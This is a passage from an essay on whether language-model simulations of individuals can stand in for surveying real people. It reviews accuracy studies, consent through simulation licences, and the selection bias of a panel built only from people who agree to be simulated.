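The best-known study is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their life stories and their views on society. The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript and told it to answer as that person. The first version of the paper reported that the simulations matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people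 matched their own answers two weeks later.

The current version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and also tests simulations that draw on each person's other survey answers.

| Basis for the prediction | Share that matched the person's own answer |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, every time | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
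| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these simulations got about two thirds of the way from the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer to the consistency of people's own answers. But it did no better than the demographic simulation at predicting what people did in games played for real money. It also exaggerated the effects of experiments, by a factor of nearly five in the median case, and its answers varied less than people's did.

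Other tests have gone worse. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulations from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their simulations. The average correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The simulations were not significantly more accurate on average than ones built from 14 demographic facts. They estimated the average person's answer about as well as asking ten people would.

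The two results are compatible. Park and colleagues now use a stronger model, and their survey asked about subjects such as politics and religion, which the interviews had often touched on. Peng and colleagues asked about many new subjects, such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. A developer asking how people feel about a product that does not exist yet would probably be asking about a new subject too.

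In September 2026 the Pew Research Center reported its own test of how well simulated samples estimate public opinion. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that they did so poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

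Simulations that make opinions look more uniform than they are would seriously distort a shared decision. Under the veto core, 40 people out of 100 who share the same objections can rule out up to 40% of the options. If the simulations show only 20 objectors, the group can rule out only up to 20%, even though nobody outvoted it.

Investors are optimistic anyway. Simile, which Park co-founded, raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). Researchers are already simulating opinions about AI policy. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) uses simulated adults with different skills to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy.

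### Does a licence to simulate someone count as asking them?

The people in Park's study agreed to something like a licence. They allowed researchers to build models that imitate them, for academic use only, and for 25 years after the study they can ask the researchers to remove their data. So it is possible to get good consent for a simulation.

But suppose a narrator grants a similar licence to a company, and the company asks her simulation whether synthetic voices should read the news. The simulation says yes, and the narrator does not know that anyone asked. She had no chance to ask what the station would do with its newsreaders, to change her mind after listening to one of them, or to decline to answer. A man who knows exactly what his wife would say about selling their house has still not consulted her if he sells it without asking. Likewise, the narrator agreed to let the company predict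 her answers, but even a perfect prediction is only good evidence of her opinion, and the company has still not consulted her.

She could go further and authorise the simulation to answer for her, much as people give a relative power of attorney. Its answers, including its mistakes, might then count as hers. But a relative with power of attorney has a legal duty to act in her interests, and she can question or replace him. If the company seeking her consent also runs the simulation, nobody in the arrangement owes her that duty. An independent body, perhaps a union or a data cooperative, would be a better choice to run it.

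There is a serious case for extending licensing in this way, because AI companies make many shared decisions and no one has time to answer thousands of questions. Without a simulation, a few employees often guess instead. Park's figures show that a simulation built from a long interview is a better guide to a person than a guess from her age and race. Licensing could also add protections that ordinary surveys lack, because she could limit the subjects, set an expiry date, see every answer given in her name and correct the wrong ones. If the simulation answered 5,000 questions a year, she could check a random 50 in under two hours and estimate how often it misrepresents her. A single answer from the real person is also an imperfect record of her views, since Park's participants changed about one answer in five within two weeks.

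The best argument against a panel of simulated people is that it would include only those who agree to be simulated, and they are likely to be more comfortable with AI than everyone else. This would be a problem even if the simulations were accurate. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, if 40 license their simulations and 60 decline, the panel would leave out the 60.

| | People | In favour of synthetic newsreaders |
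|---|---|---|
| Licensed a simulation | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| Declined | 60 | 15 (25%) |
| Whole town | 100 | 45 (45%) |

Even if every simulation answered exactly as the person it simulates would, the panel would still report 75% support in a town where most people are opposed. Anyone who refused to be simulated because she distrusts AI would have left her objection out of the count. Adjusting the panel to match the town's age, sex and income would not fix this if people who share those traits differ in how they feel about AI.

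An individual licence avoids this problem because a refusal takes effect for the person who refuses. In a shared decision, people who decline a licence lose their say but still get the outcome. This is a good reason not to replace asking the public with a licensed panel, however accurate simulations become. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees methods at the Pew Research Center, takes a similar view in its *Q&A*. She accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but holds that the point of polling is to ask real people.

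The polling company Gallup interviewed about 1,000 members of its panel and is working with Simile to test simulations built from those interviews. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, write that Gallup will not use the simulations for its published estimates of public opinion or present their answers as human ones. It may use them to try out questions before putting them to people. A developer could likewise use simulations to find out which wordings confuse people and which options are likely to divide them, and then ask the people themselves.
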